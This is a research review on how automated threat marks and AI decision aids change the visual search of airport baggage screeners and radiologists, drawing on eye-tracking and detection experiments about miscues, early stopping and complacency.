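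People could see only the part of the image inside a window, which measured 180 by 142 pixels, or about 6% of the full 714 by 562. The computer logged how much of the image each person had uncovered before answering. This measure is similar to coverage, but it doesn't require assuming a useful field of view, because nothing outside the window was visible.

In half of the experiment, a simulated aid gave people a cue about the whole image. A red or green circle appeared before the bag. The bag image then had a border in the same colour and a label that read "threat item" or "no threat" in German. People had five or ten seconds per image, depending on their group.

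The aid was right 85% of the time, and its errors were mostly false alarms. In each block of 60 images, half of which contained a threat, it raised eight false alarms and missed one threat. A green border was therefore correct on 22 of 23 images, and a red border on 29 of 37. Anyone who noticed this had good reason to trust the green border almost completely and the red border somewhat less.

People searched less when the aid was available, but only on harmless images, where they stopped sooner and uncovered less than they did on their own. The difference between harmless images and images with a threat shrank from 22 to 18 percentage points in uncovered area and from 2.8 to 2.3 seconds in response time. With the aid available, one person answered the harmless images without uncovering any part of them. On images with a threat, the aid made no significant difference to the area uncovered,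 as one would expect from a cue that doesn't give a location, since the person still has to search for the threat.

The shorter search did not make people miss more threats. The published averages imply a hit rate of about 90% both with and without the aid. With the aid, overall accuracy fell slightly, from 88.3% to 86.3%, because wrong alarms on harmless bags rose from about 13% to about 17%.

The experiment was poorly suited to detecting that kind of harm, however. Each person met only two threats that the aid had missed, both near the end of a block. Even if everybody had overlooked both, the average would have changed little, because each person saw 60 threats with the aid. The experiment does show that people stop searching early when a reliable aid raises no alarm. At an airport, a screener who stops early because an EDSCB has raised no alarm also stops looking for knives.

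### Learned locations and limited time

Rieger and colleagues also included a location cue unrelated to the automation. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the threats appeared in the same quarter of the image. People evidently learned this, because they took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond to threats in that quarter and 3.0 seconds to respond to threats elsewhere. They also uncovered less of the image when the threat was in the usual quarter (26%) than when it was elsewhere (30%).

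The effect of this habit on accuracy depended on the time limit. With ten seconds per image, people were equally accurate wherever the threat was. With five seconds, they were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when the threat was outside the usual quarter. People seem to have searched the likely area first and then the rest, which would explain why they were less accurate elsewhere only when time ran out.

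Marks may do more than change the order of the search in this way, so a generous time limit may not be enough to protect unmarked threats. When a mark indicates only a quarter of the image, the region is vague, and finding nothing there leaves open whether the bag contains a threat. But a frame surrounds one object, and a screener who has identified that object as a shampoo bottle may feel that the search is finished and the bag can be cleared.

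Time pressure did not make people depend more on the aid. The group with five seconds was less accurate (83.7%, compared with 90.4% for the other group) and uncovered less of the harmless images, but the aid did not change its search any more than it changed the other group's. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier studies found greater dependence under pressure but had imposed much tighter time limits. The eyes can also jump across a bag much faster than a hand can drag a window over it, so ten seconds of searching with a mouse is not equivalent to ten seconds of searching with the eyes.

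The slowness of the mouse could also affect the main result by exaggerating early stopping, because people may give up sooner when looking at one more area takes more effort than an eye movement. The method also removes peripheral vision, which probably matters a good deal in bag search, since McCarley's participants found many knives without fixating them. Rieger and colleagues think this does little damage to their conclusions, because people find it hard to identify objects in the periphery.

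In the same study, people uncovered an average of 47% of a harmless image but only 27% of an image with a threat, because they stopped once they had found it. If an aid helps people find the threat in ten more images in every hundred, and they uncover 27% of each of those images instead of 47%, average coverage falls by two percentage points even though nobody has become less careful. Coverage fell by about that much in the location experiment with letters. If that experiment's average included images on which people had found the target, some or all of the fall could have come from people finding it sooner.

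### Radiologists with a real AI system

Novices in a laboratory have no established way of searching, and they may follow a simulated aid more readily than an expert would follow a real one. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the gaze of 12 breast screening radiologists from ten institutions, with 4 to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without an AI system that regulators have approved for clinical use. The system gives regions of the image a suspicion score from 1 to 100, so it shows a location, as a threat mark does, and a degree of confidence.

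| Average per reading | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Healthy cases correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Time until first fixation on the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Fixation time on the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Coverage of the breast | 11.1% | 9.5% |

Only the last two differences in the table were statistically significant. The rise in the share of cancers found narrowly missed the usual threshold, but a broader measure of accuracy improved clearly, from 0.93 to 0.97. This measure can be read as the probability that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one.

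The radiologists looked at the cancer no sooner with the AI than without it, but they reached it within four seconds either way, which left little room for improvement. With the AI, they looked at it for a second longer, just as people in Goh's experiment spent more time on the target with the green circle than with the border. For experts, then, the AI seems to help more with judging a suspicious spot than with finding it.

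Coverage fell by about a seventh. The radiologists took as long with the AI as without it, so finding targets sooner and ending the search early doesn't explain the drop. Gommers and colleagues conclude that the radiologists spent more fixation time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they describe this as a more efficient search.

The radiologists' search was efficient only if the tissue they skipped was healthy. The averages combine all 75 cancers, regardless of AI score, so they don't show whether radiologists became more likely to miss a cancer with a low score. In the location experiment with letters, marks also improved the average over all targets, which works out at about 87%, up from 81%, but people missed far more of the unmarked targets. Radiologists could likewise have missed more of the low-scoring cancers even though their average improved.

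Marks may also do more harm in bag screening than in mammography. Half of the women in the experiment had cancer, whereas threats in bags are rare, and screeners have less information about which areas they can safely skip. They also often have half as much time as these radiologists took.

AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British eye-tracking study of CT colonography, in which readers search CT scans of the large bowel for growths called polyps. With CAD, readers looked at the polyps sooner but spent more time interpreting the scans. The radiologists who read mammograms showed neither change.

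Perhaps a mark saves more searching in a three-dimensional scan, because nobody can take in the whole scan at a glance. If so, marks might attract more attention from screeners who use CT machines than from those who view flat images. This is only a guess based on one press report about a different part of medicine.

Even in radiology, few studies have measured how CAD displays affect how radiologists start a search, check what they find and examine the rest of the image, according to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. The paper, which deals with chest X-rays, also warns that marks visible from the start may immediately alter the search strategy. Airport screeners normally see marks this way, together with the image.

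### The unpublished airport experiment

An experiment that CASRA announced in June 2025 comes closest to filling the gap. It recorded how long airport security officers looked at threats with and without APIDS. CASRA wanted to know how much a correct mark increases detection, whether missed threats by the system have a negative effect, and whether screeners focus less when they use it.

CASRA had not finished analysing the data by then and appears to have published no results since. Its publication list in July 2026 included no eye-tracking paper on APIDS.

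Each of the three questions needs a different comparison. For correct marks, researchers need only compare the same threats with and without a frame. For missed threats, they must compare unmarked threats with the same threats seen by screeners who have no system, and count search errors and recognition errors separately. More search errors would suggest that the marks had disrupted the search, while more recognition errors might also occur because screeners believed the machine would have marked a real threat.

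Images without marks are the best way to answer the question about focus. If screeners behave like Rieger's novices, they will finish these images sooner and look at less of each one, but if they behave like the radiologists, they will take as long as before and distribute the time differently. Averaging over all images would mix these changes with the effect of the marks themselves.

An APIDS could also change gaze more than an EDSCB does. An EDSCB does not search for knives, so screeners who work with one always have a reason to look at the whole bag. An APIDS does search for knives, and the more of them it marks, the less reason a screener has to expect one outside the frames.

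## Missed threats that the automation did not mark

Researchers have no published gaze recordings of how screeners deal with unmarked threats, so they have to judge this from screeners' answers. None of the bag-image experiments in this section recorded eye movements. They can show how often people missed an unmarked threat, but they cannot show whether people failed to look at it or looked at it without recognizing it.

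When an image has no marks, the screener may assume the bag is harmless and search too briefly. When the automation marks an object other than the threat (a miscue), the screener may check that object and then stop searching. An average over all unmarked threats mixes these two cases, and several experiments include only one of them.

### Miscues with professional screeners

The best evidence on miscues comes from the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, who tested certified screeners on 534 colour images with marks from a simulated EDSCB. The analysis covered 99 screeners in three groups, which differed only in where the wrong marks appeared.

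| Images | False-alarm group | Miscue group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 with an explosive device | 48 marked correctly | 48 marked correctly | 48 marked correctly |
| 32 with a gun | no marks | 16 miscues | 8 miscues |
| 32 with a knife | no marks | 16 miscues | 8 miscues |
| 406 harmless | 32 false alarms | no marks | 16 false alarms |

Every group saw 80 marks, of which 48 were correct. The researchers told the screeners the system's hit rate and false alarm rate, and explained that a wrong mark could appear either on a harmless bag or on a bag with a gun or knife elsewhere in it. They did not say how often each kind of wrong mark occurred. The screeners could get a sense of this from 66 practice images with feedback, but they got no feedback during the test.

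The miscue group and the mixed group found fewer knives than the false-alarm group. The difference was about 8 percentage points, or two to three of the 32 knives per screener, and was statistically significant for both groups, though not by a wide margin (p = .04 and p = .02). Response times did not differ, so the false-alarm group did not find more knives by taking longer. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they stopped harmless bags or how quickly they cleared them.

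Miscues had no clear effect on gun detection. The miscue group did not differ significantly from the false-alarm group in how many guns it found. The mixed group found significantly fewer guns than the false-alarm group, although it had half as many miscues as the miscue group. Huegli and colleagues had expected miscues to impair gun detection less than knife detection, because guns are larger than knives and vary less in shape.

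The experiment shows that screeners find fewer knives with a system that produces miscues than with one whose errors all fall on harmless bags. Because no group worked without marks, it can't show whether screeners would have found more knives with no system at all. The false-alarm group's system was also unrealistic, since a real EDSCB can't limit its false alarms to bags without knives.

Two details of the method affect the size of the loss. The researchers excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, which may have removed some of the effect if miscues do serious harm to a few people. They also counted a hit only if the screener had clicked on the threat. A screener who clicked on the framed object and then on "NOT OK" had therefore missed the knife, although at an airport the bag would have gone to secondary search. A colleague there might well find the knife by opening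 the bag, but probably not by only testing it for traces of explosives.

### Did the loss occur only in bags with a miscue?

The additional misses were probably not confined to knives in bags where a frame had drawn screeners to something else. In the miscue group, 16 of the 32 knives had a miscue. If the group's overall loss of 8 points came only from those 16, the loss on them was 16 points. In the mixed group, only eight knives had a miscue, so the same harm per miscue would have produced an overall loss of only 4 points. But the mixed group did no better than the miscue group. To lose 8 points overall through eight miscued knives, it would have had to lose 32 points on those knives.

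Chance may explain the discrepancy. If screeners find 70% of the knives (the paper shows the real rates only in a chart), then with about 33 screeners per group and 32 knives each, chance alone gives the difference between two groups a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Differences in skill between screeners make it larger, so a true gap of 4 points could easily go undetected. The mixed group may also have been slightly weaker from the start. It had the lowest hit rate for explosive devices too, though not significantly so, and the researchers describe no pre-test comparing the groups' skill.

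Huegli and colleagues suggest instead that miscues do more harm when they are mixed with ordinary false alarms. In the miscue group, every marked bag contained a threat, so a screener who recognised that the framed object was harmless could learn that there must be a gun or a knife elsewhere in the bag. In the mixed group, a bag with a wrongly marked object had an even chance of being harmless, so screeners had less reason to keep looking. This is plausible, and it would mean that the miscue group's results underestimate the harm at a real checkpoint, where wrongly marked bags are almost always harmless.

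Screeners may also have missed more knives in images with no mark. When the researchers moved the wrong marks between harmless bags and bags with a threat, they also changed how many of the 454 unmarked images contained a threat. There were 80 (18%) in the false-alarm group, 64 (14%) in the mixed group and 48 (11%) in the miscue group. People report fewer targets when targets are rare, so screeners who saw miscues may have become readier to clear an unmarked bag. The results for explosive devices partly test this idea. If screeners had become much readier, they should also have missed more unmarked explosive devices, but the overall hit rate for these devices was almost the same in the miscue group (92%) as in the false-alarm group (93%). Knives are harder to find, though, so a small change in readiness could affect them more.

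Huegli and colleagues could settle much of this with the screeners' answers they already hold. They would need to compare the hit rate for miscued knives with the hit rate for the same knives in the false-alarm group, and do the same for the knives without a mark. The data are not public because they contain security-sensitive information, but they are available in aggregated form on request. Eye tracking, which the researchers propose, would show whether the screeners had looked at the knives they missed. Without hit rates for each image, though, even a good gaze recording might not show which misses the miscues caused.

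### Threats in images with no mark

In the same experiment, the system left 16 of the 64 explosive devices unmarked and placed no wrong marks on those images. Overall, screeners found 93% of the devices in the false-alarm group, 92% in the miscue group and 90% in the mixed group.

The paper gives no separate hit rate for the unmarked devices, but the overall rates set a lower limit. If screeners found every marked device, those account for 75 percentage points of the overall hit rate of 90–93%. The other 15 to 18 points must come from the quarter of devices without a mark, so screeners found at least 60–72% of them. If they found only 95% of the marked devices, they must have found 75–87% of the unmarked ones. They clearly did not depend on the frame to recognise a bomb. They may still have missed a fair number of unmarked devices, and without an unaided group we can't tell whether the absence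 of a mark caused any of those misses.

An earlier experiment, described in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), included a system that missed far more. Professional screeners searched two-view images for guns, knives and explosives with one of three simulated EDSCB, which put red frames around suspected explosives. The systems had hit rates of 86%, 60% and 21%, with false alarm rates of 20%, 5% and 5%. With each system, screeners still found between 79% and 88% of the complete explosive devices. Even if they found only 79% with the system that had the 21% hit rate, they must have found at least 73% of the devices it did not mark.

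Screeners were less successful with explosive material that had no detonator or other bomb components. They were less confident about it and found it harder to detect unaided, so the two systems with higher hit rates helped a great deal. But with the system that had a 20% false alarm rate, screeners dismissed about half of the correct marks on this material. An unmarked threat is a serious problem mainly when the screener could not have recognised it alone, and screeners often dismiss even correct marks on such threats.

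These experiments provide little evidence about how screeners work with a system that is almost always right. When a system marks only 21% of the bombs, screeners have little reason to search less carefully because a frame is missing, but they have more reason if they have learned from experience that the system rarely misses anything. No published experiment with professionals appears to have tested such a system with enough unmarked threats to measure the effect.

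In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues had 120 psychology students search 256 greyscale bag images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. A simulated aid put a red frame around any suspected weapon. If it found none, it displayed "No target" in green, which is more reassuring than a missing frame. The aid was correct on 72% of images for half of the students and on 91% for the other half. Misses and false alarms were equally frequent and there were no miscues, so the less reliable aid left 36 of the 128 threats unmarked and the more reliable one left 12.

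The students reported a threat on 23% of the unmarked images with the less reliable aid and on 15% with the more reliable one. The paper doesn't separate these reports into hits and false alarms, but they can be estimated by assuming that students treated unmarked images in the same way in both groups. Let *h* be the share of unmarked threats that they reported, and *f* the share of unmarked harmless bags that they wrongly reported. The unmarked images contained threats in 28.1% of cases in one group and 9.4% in the other, so:

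0.281*h* + 0.719*f* = 0.232

0.094*h* + 0.906*f* = 0.146

The calculation suggests that students reported about 56% of the threats (*h*) and 10% of the harmless bags (*f*) in unmarked images. For marked images, the same calculation suggests that they reported about 90% of the marked threats and again about 10% of the harmless bags.

These estimates fit the published sensitivity results fairly well. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person separates images with a threat from harmless ones. It is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The estimated shares give a d′ of 2.1 with the less reliable aid and 2.4 with the more reliable one, compared with the published averages of 2.2 and 2.5.

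The assumption that both groups treated unmarked images alike is weak. Students with the better aid had more reason to believe "No target", so they may have found fewer than 56% of the unmarked threats, and the other group may have found more. The main test also had no unaided group, so part of the difference between 90% and 56% is the benefit of a correct mark.

Interviews by Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, give some support to the idea that people check less when the machine is better. Eighteen graduate students searched colour images of the kind used in subway security, in which a simulated aid put a red frame around any forbidden item it detected. Those who knew the aid was 70% reliable felt compelled to check every image it labelled "Safe", while those with a 90% reliable aid were willing to follow its advice. With only six people per group and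 no separate hit rate for unmarked threats, this is at most a hint that a better machine could leave fewer threats unmarked yet make each of those more likely to get through.

### Stopping the right bag for the wrong reason

An experiment that counts only the final answer records a hit even when a screener stops the bag because of a miscue. Threat image projection does the same.

In *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018) tested different types of aid on 140 untrained participants. Twenty worked without aid. The others had marks, whole-image cues, or a free choice of marks, whole-image cues or no cue, and the aid was either more or less reliable. People with marks performed best and answered fastest. Free choice did not help, because people only used it to pick the kind of help they preferred. Marks would be expected to improve average performance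 if most of them are correct, but that average could hide a considerable loss on miscued threats.

The same group's next experiment offers a way to look for that loss. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students on 265 greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. They excluded one student, which left four groups of 15. Half of the screeners and half of the students worked without the aid, and the rest could switch between no cue, a whole-image cue and a mark at any time. The aid was 75% reliable. It raised an alarm for every image with a threat, so the experiment has no data on threats in images without an alarm. Its errors were split equally between false alarms and miscues, so anybody who chose marks got a miscue on about a quarter of the threats.

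Participants had to click on the suspicious object before they could stop the bag, and the paper gives the share of threats they clicked on correctly. The other two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the group averages for d′ and response bias (the general tendency to answer that there is or isn't a threat).

| | Screeners alone | Screeners with aid | Students alone | Students with aid |
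|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bags with a threat that they stopped | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| Threats that they clicked on | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Harmless bags that they stopped | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |

With the aid, professional screeners stopped about eight more of every hundred bags that contained a threat, but clicked on the threat in only four more. The number of these bags they stopped for the wrong object rose from about two to about six per hundred, and for students it rose from about six to about ten. Miscues should produce this pattern if people sometimes accept the framed object.

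The evidence is thin, though, because each figure rests on 15 people and the screeners' improvement in clicking on threats was not statistically significant. Three of the 15 screeners with the aid never turned it on. Others chose the whole-image cue, which cannot produce a miscue because a border around a bag that contains a threat is correct. The marks could therefore have a larger effect on people who used them than the table shows. The paper's discussion section also says the aid made people report fewer threats, which contradicts the paper's published averages. The table uses the averages.

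### Trust, compliance and skill

Screeners' trust ratings do not clearly support the idea that they miss unmarked threats because they trust the machine too much. In the 2025 experiment, the average rating was about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 in all three groups, although the groups with miscues missed more knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that miscues did not affect screeners' opinion of the system because they judged it by how well it detected explosives.

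Screeners complied with correct marks far more often than with wrong ones, and the miscue group complied with wrong marks less than the other two groups did. Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners recognised many of the miscues and were not complacent. But compliance required a click on the marked object. If a screener noticed the unmarked knife and clicked on that instead, the computer recorded non-compliance, whereas a harmless bag had no threat to click on. Low compliance also doesn't mean that screeners found the threat, because they may have dismissed the mark and cleared the bag.

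The screeners in the 2019 experiment seemed from their behaviour to trust the aid more than the students did, although both groups gave it similar trust ratings. The screeners reported a threat after 76% of its alarms, compared with 58% for students, and agreed with 96% of its all-clears, compared with 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues think that experienced screeners are better at estimating an aid's reliability, and point out that 76% is almost the same as this aid's reliability of 75%.

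Skill alone could explain the difference, because people who judge bags well will agree more often with an aid that is usually right. About 80% of the aid's alarms were on bags that contained a threat. Screeners working without the aid stopped about 76% of such bags and 6% of the harmless ones, so they would have agreed with about 62% of the alarms without seeing them. Students working without the aid would have agreed with about 41%. For the all-clears, which were always correct, the figures would be 94% for screeners and 89% for students. The gap between the two groups is therefore about as large without the aid as with it.

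Compliance rises when the marks are correct more often. CASRA reports that in the earlier experiment with three simulated EDSCB, screeners complied with 48% of the alarms when half of them were correct, and with 28% and 32% when three in ten were correct. In the experiment with 120 students, compliance was 82% with the more reliable aid and 67% with the less reliable one. The students underestimated the reliability of both versions, putting the 91% reliable one at about 71% and the 72% reliable one at about 62%, and gave both similar trust ratings.

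In that experiment, the false alarms framed objects that somewhat resembled a weapon for half of the students, and objects that did not for the other half. Students with the more convincing false alarms had lower sensitivity (2.1 compared with 2.6) and complied more often (79% compared with 70%). Chavaillaz and colleagues also gave half of the students a short explanation of why the aid could mistake a harmless object for a weapon. The explanation did not improve detection, and it slowed their answers on images with a threat from 1.4 to 1.6 seconds. A miscue might do more harm on a convincing object than on a pair of shoes, but the experiment included no miscues, since all of its false alarms were on harmless bags.

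### Why students and screeners may differ

The students in Goh's related 2005 paper missed most of the knives when the mark was a miscue. For the professional screeners in the 2025 study, even if the whole loss fell on miscued images, it was about 16 points per miscued knife in the miscue group and 32 in the mixed group. Skill probably explains part of the difference, because a screener who can recognise a knife without help has less to gain from a mark and probably less to lose from a wrong one. In the 2019 experiment, where students and screeners had the same greyscale images and the same aid, the aid raised the share of threats that people clicked on by 15 points for students but only 4 for screeners.

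The experiments also used different images, and Huegli and colleagues suggest that the colour in theirs reduced the effect of miscues by making threats stand out. They had also warned their screeners that a marked bag could contain a gun or a knife outside the marked area, while students and screeners in the 2019 experiment were told only that the aid might sometimes fail.

The type of threat an aid searches for may matter as much as any of these factors. The aids in the student experiments searched for guns and knives, the same threats that the students had to find. A student who suspected a knife therefore had reason to doubt it if the aid marked only a hairdryer. Trained screeners know that an EDSCB does not search for knives, but miscues still caused them to miss some. The 2019 experiment is the only one here in which professionals used an aid that searched for guns and knives, and its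 15 aided screeners are too few to show whether miscues from an APIDS would cause them to miss more threats than miscues from an EDSCB.

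## Why a mark in one place leads to a miss in another

When the machine marks the wrong place in a bag (a miscue), a screener may clear the bag and miss a knife beside the mark for at least four reasons. The mark may have drawn their eyes away at the start (capture). They may have stopped searching after dealing with the mark (early stopping). They may have spent time on the mark that they would otherwise have spent on the rest of the bag (reallocation). Or they may have looked at the knife and dismissed it because the machine had not marked it (reassurance). Each should leave a different pattern in the gaze recording.

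| Explanation | Gaze on an image with a miscue | Time to clear a harmless bag with a mark | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The eyes go to the mark first and reach the threat later, but the rest of the search is normal | Longer | Search error, and only if time runs out |
| Early stopping | Few fixations follow once the screener has finished with the mark | Shorter, or unchanged if the check takes as long as the search it replaces | Search error |
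| Reallocation | The eyes stay on the mark or return to it, and spend less time everywhere else | Unchanged | Mostly search error |
| Reassurance | Coverage is normal, but the eyes leave the threat soon after reaching it | Unchanged or slightly shorter | Recognition error, also on images with no mark |

A simple model of search quantifies these differences. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, assume that people inspect *n* objects one at a time, for *T* seconds each, and need a further *a* seconds to confirm and answer. Finding a target takes *a* + *nT*/2 on average, because people reach it about halfway through. By the same logic, clearing a harmless image takes *a* + *nT*.

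In a hypothetical bag of 12 objects, a screener who spends 0.3 seconds on each object and 0.4 seconds on the answer needs 4.0 seconds to clear the bag. Suppose a frame around one object makes the screener look at it for an extra 0.9 seconds. Under capture, the screener still inspects everything and takes 4.9 seconds. Under reallocation, they keep to 4.0 seconds and leave three of the 11 unframed objects uninspected. A screener who stops after the framed object and five others takes 3.1 seconds and leaves six uninspected. But one who stops after the framed object and eight others takes 4.0 seconds, the same as under reallocation, so researchers can't distinguish stopping early from reallocation by response time alone.

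### Conspicuous objects that people avoid looking at

Psychologists usually study capture by adding a conspicuous but irrelevant object to a display. In a classic experiment by Theeuwes, people took longer to find a green circle when one of the other shapes was red. Every display contained a target, so nobody had to decide when to give up.

In *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 40 participants, with an average age of about 19, who had to decide whether a display of eight lines contained a vertical blue one. On half of the displays, one line was red, four times as large as the others, and appeared a tenth of a second after them. This line was never the target.

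The red line delayed the first fixation on the target from 518 to 555 milliseconds and raised the share of missed targets from 4.2% to 6.5%. When there was no target, people answered sooner with the red line than without it (1.65 seconds compared with 1.73), made fewer eye movements and searched less of the display. Yet they mostly avoided looking at the red line, fixating it on 13% of the displays that had one, compared with 30% for an arbitrarily chosen ordinary line on the other displays.

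A delay of 37 milliseconds is far too short to explain a missed knife at a checkpoint. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners typically used about 3.4 of their 15 seconds on a bag with an explosive device. Even a delay of a full second would have left them enough time to search the rest of the bag. If a frame causes misses because it is conspicuous, it more likely does so by shortening the search, as the red line did.

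A conspicuous object can disturb a search even when people mostly avoid looking at it, so in a test with screeners, a short dwell on the frame would not prove that the frame was harmless. Screeners do have more reason to look at a frame than Shaikh's participants had to look at the red line, because a frame sometimes marks a real threat.

Part of the effect seems to be involuntary. In *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy* (Lawrence, Cochrane and colleagues, 2023), stressing speed or accuracy changed how much a distractor shortened the search but did not eliminate the effect. According to *A shared feature between the salient distractor and target*, the effect reverses when the distractor has a feature in common with the target, and people take longer to give up. Perhaps a frame around a bundle of cables makes screeners keep searching, while one around a shampoo bottle makes them stop,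 but nobody appears to have tested this with bags.

### After a first find

Radiologists have known for more than 50 years that a reader who finds one abnormality becomes more likely to miss another in the same image. They named this "satisfaction of search", assuming that the reader feels satisfied and stops searching early. Cognitive scientists prefer "subsequent search misses" because it doesn't presuppose the cause. A 2021 review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues uses both terms in its title, *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*.

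The assumption that people search less after finding one target has had mixed support. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies in which Berbaum and colleagues added an artificial nodule to chest images that already contained a real abnormality. With flat X-rays, radiologists missed more of the real abnormalities when the nodule was there, but their total reading time did not change significantly. Total reading time did not change significantly with CT scans either, but readers, most of them still in training, spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others.

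Hollingworth and colleagues then tested whether people miss a second target because they stop searching too soon. Sixty novices and a smaller group of radiologists searched pictures of forests for faint faces, with up to two faces in each picture, no automated marks and no gaze recording. They had to average 30 seconds per picture. Both groups found fewer of the hard-to-see faces when the picture also contained an easy one. People gave up sooner after finding the easy face, and those who gave up soonest had the largest drop in hard faces found. This correlation does not prove that stopping early caused the misses, because hurried people may be careless in other ways too, but it is good evidence for an explanation that earlier reviews had largely set aside.

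*The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search* points out that people keep searching after a first find, so stopping cannot be the whole cause of subsequent misses. Two other explanations are perceptual set and resource depletion. In perceptual set, finding one type of target tunes the searcher to similar targets, so the searcher overlooks a different type. In resource depletion, the first find continues to occupy the searcher's attention.

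Huegli and colleagues suggest that miscues may make screeners stop searching, citing evidence that people miss a second target more often when it looks unlike the first. That evidence seems to fit perceptual set at least as well as it fits stopping early. A screener who has just examined a frame for explosive material may be looking for more of the same and pass over a thin blade while still searching, perhaps even while looking directly at it.

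Resolving a mark also differs from finding a target. A screener who accepts the framed object as a bomb has found a first target, so the radiology research applies fairly directly. But that screener stops the bag, and a colleague may find the knife in secondary search. The more dangerous case is a screener who rejects the frame and clears the bag. This screener has found nothing, and any satisfaction comes from having dealt with the alarm. Experiments on second targets don't cover this case because they measure what happens after a first target is found.

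### Misleading marks from a reliable system

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) analysed data from 163 people, nearly all recruited online, who looked for a letter T among L-shapes in noise that imitated breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. In the other two groups, a red circle appeared on every image with a T and on half of the images without one. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time in one group and 25% of the time in the other. The study did not record gaze.

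| | No circles | Circle on 75% of targets | Circle on 25% of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, circle on the target | 63% | 89% | 84% |
| Hit rate, circle on another letter | 63% | 42% | 62% |
| Time to find the target, circle on another letter | 3.3 s | 3.4 s | 3.6 s |
| Time to clear an image with a circle | 4.4 s | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |
| Time to clear an image without a circle | 4.4 s | 3.5 s | 4.4 s |

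(The first column gives results for images without circles. The times are for correct answers only.)

A misplaced circle lowered people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when circles were usually right, but hardly at all when they were usually wrong. The circles were the same color and size in both groups, so the difference must come from how much people had learned to trust them, not from how strongly their appearance drew attention.

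Stopping early was partly reasonable. In 300 images, the more reliable system circled a wrong letter on 25 images with a T and on 100 without one. After a person rejected the circled letter, the chance of a T elsewhere was therefore 20% (25 in 125), down from 33% before they saw the circle, which gave them a reason to stop. With the less reliable system, rejecting the circled letter raised the chance to 43% (75 in 175), which gave them a reason to continue. Moher and colleagues give 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all images with a circle, including those where the circle was right.

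At an airport, when a screener rejects a wrong frame from an EDSCB, the chance that the bag contains a knife stays roughly at its usual level, which is close to zero. This favours ending the search. In the 2025 experiment, a wrong frame gave the miscue group a reason to keep looking, yet this group found fewer knives than the false-alarm group. This is some evidence against the explanation that screeners deliberately stop early. But the practice images included just four guns and four knives, so screeners had little chance to learn that a wrong frame was a reason to keep looking.

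In Moher's study, the group with the more reliable circles also hurried on images that had none. They cleared these images almost a second faster than the group with no circles did, and a circle made them only another quarter of a second faster. A reliable system seems to make people less thorough in general, and slightly less thorough still when an image is marked.

### Unchanged response times

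Neither Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe in 2012 nor Huegli and colleagues found that marks changed response times. This result fits reallocation, which the gaze of the radiologists in Gommers's study also seems to support. But it may not rule out early stopping, because the CT readers in Berbaum's study searched most of the scan less while taking about the same total time.

Huegli and colleagues calculated each screener's median time for a whole category of images, which makes a change even harder to see. Of the 406 harmless images, at most 32 had a mark, and in the miscue group none did. A screener could have halved their time on all 32 without changing the median much. The median for knives combined bags with and without a miscue, and it would have stayed about the same if screeners had given up early on some miscued bags and searched longer on others.

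The groups compared were also made up of different people, who vary widely in speed. For bags with explosive devices, the false-alarm group averaged 3.3 seconds (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 4.0). An effect of a quarter of a second, as in Moher's experiment, would be hard to detect with an interval that wide.

The gaze data from the 2012 letter searches are more informative. People with marks left more of the unmarked targets unfixated than people without marks did, but only in the location experiment, where the targets were hard to find. This suggests a failure of search rather than reassurance. Either early stopping or reallocation could explain it, since both can leave a target unfixated. As Moher and colleagues note, some images also had several marks, which makes it hard to tell when a person had finished with the marks and what they did next.

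Reallocation describes the misses more than it explains them. An explanation would also need a reason why people keep their total viewing time constant, such as a habitual pace or a queue of passengers. They don't always keep it constant, since AuntMinnieEurope reported that computer-aided detection (CAD) made readers of bowel scans take longer.

### Complacency and the missing frame

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. It often shows up as automation bias, which Warden and colleagues describe as following a system's recommendation without adequately examining the information behind it. A complacent bag screener might accept a frame too readily or take the absence of a frame as a sign of safety.

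Huegli and colleagues argue that the screeners were not complacent, because their compliance with wrong marks was low and because nobody could become complacent when only 48 of 80 marks were correct. These arguments are sound for how screeners respond to marks, but they don't cover how screeners respond to images without one. Only 16 of the 454 unmarked images contained an explosive device, so more than 96% of them were free of explosives. A screener who distrusted the marks could still have good reason to assume that an unmarked image contained no explosives.

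A better argument against reassurance in this experiment is that the machine searched only for explosives. Reassurance should therefore have led screeners to miss unmarked bombs, but the groups differed in how many knives they found. The experiment had no unaided group, so it is unknown whether reassurance also caused screeners to miss bombs. Reassurance would be a much more plausible explanation with an APIDS, which does search for knives.

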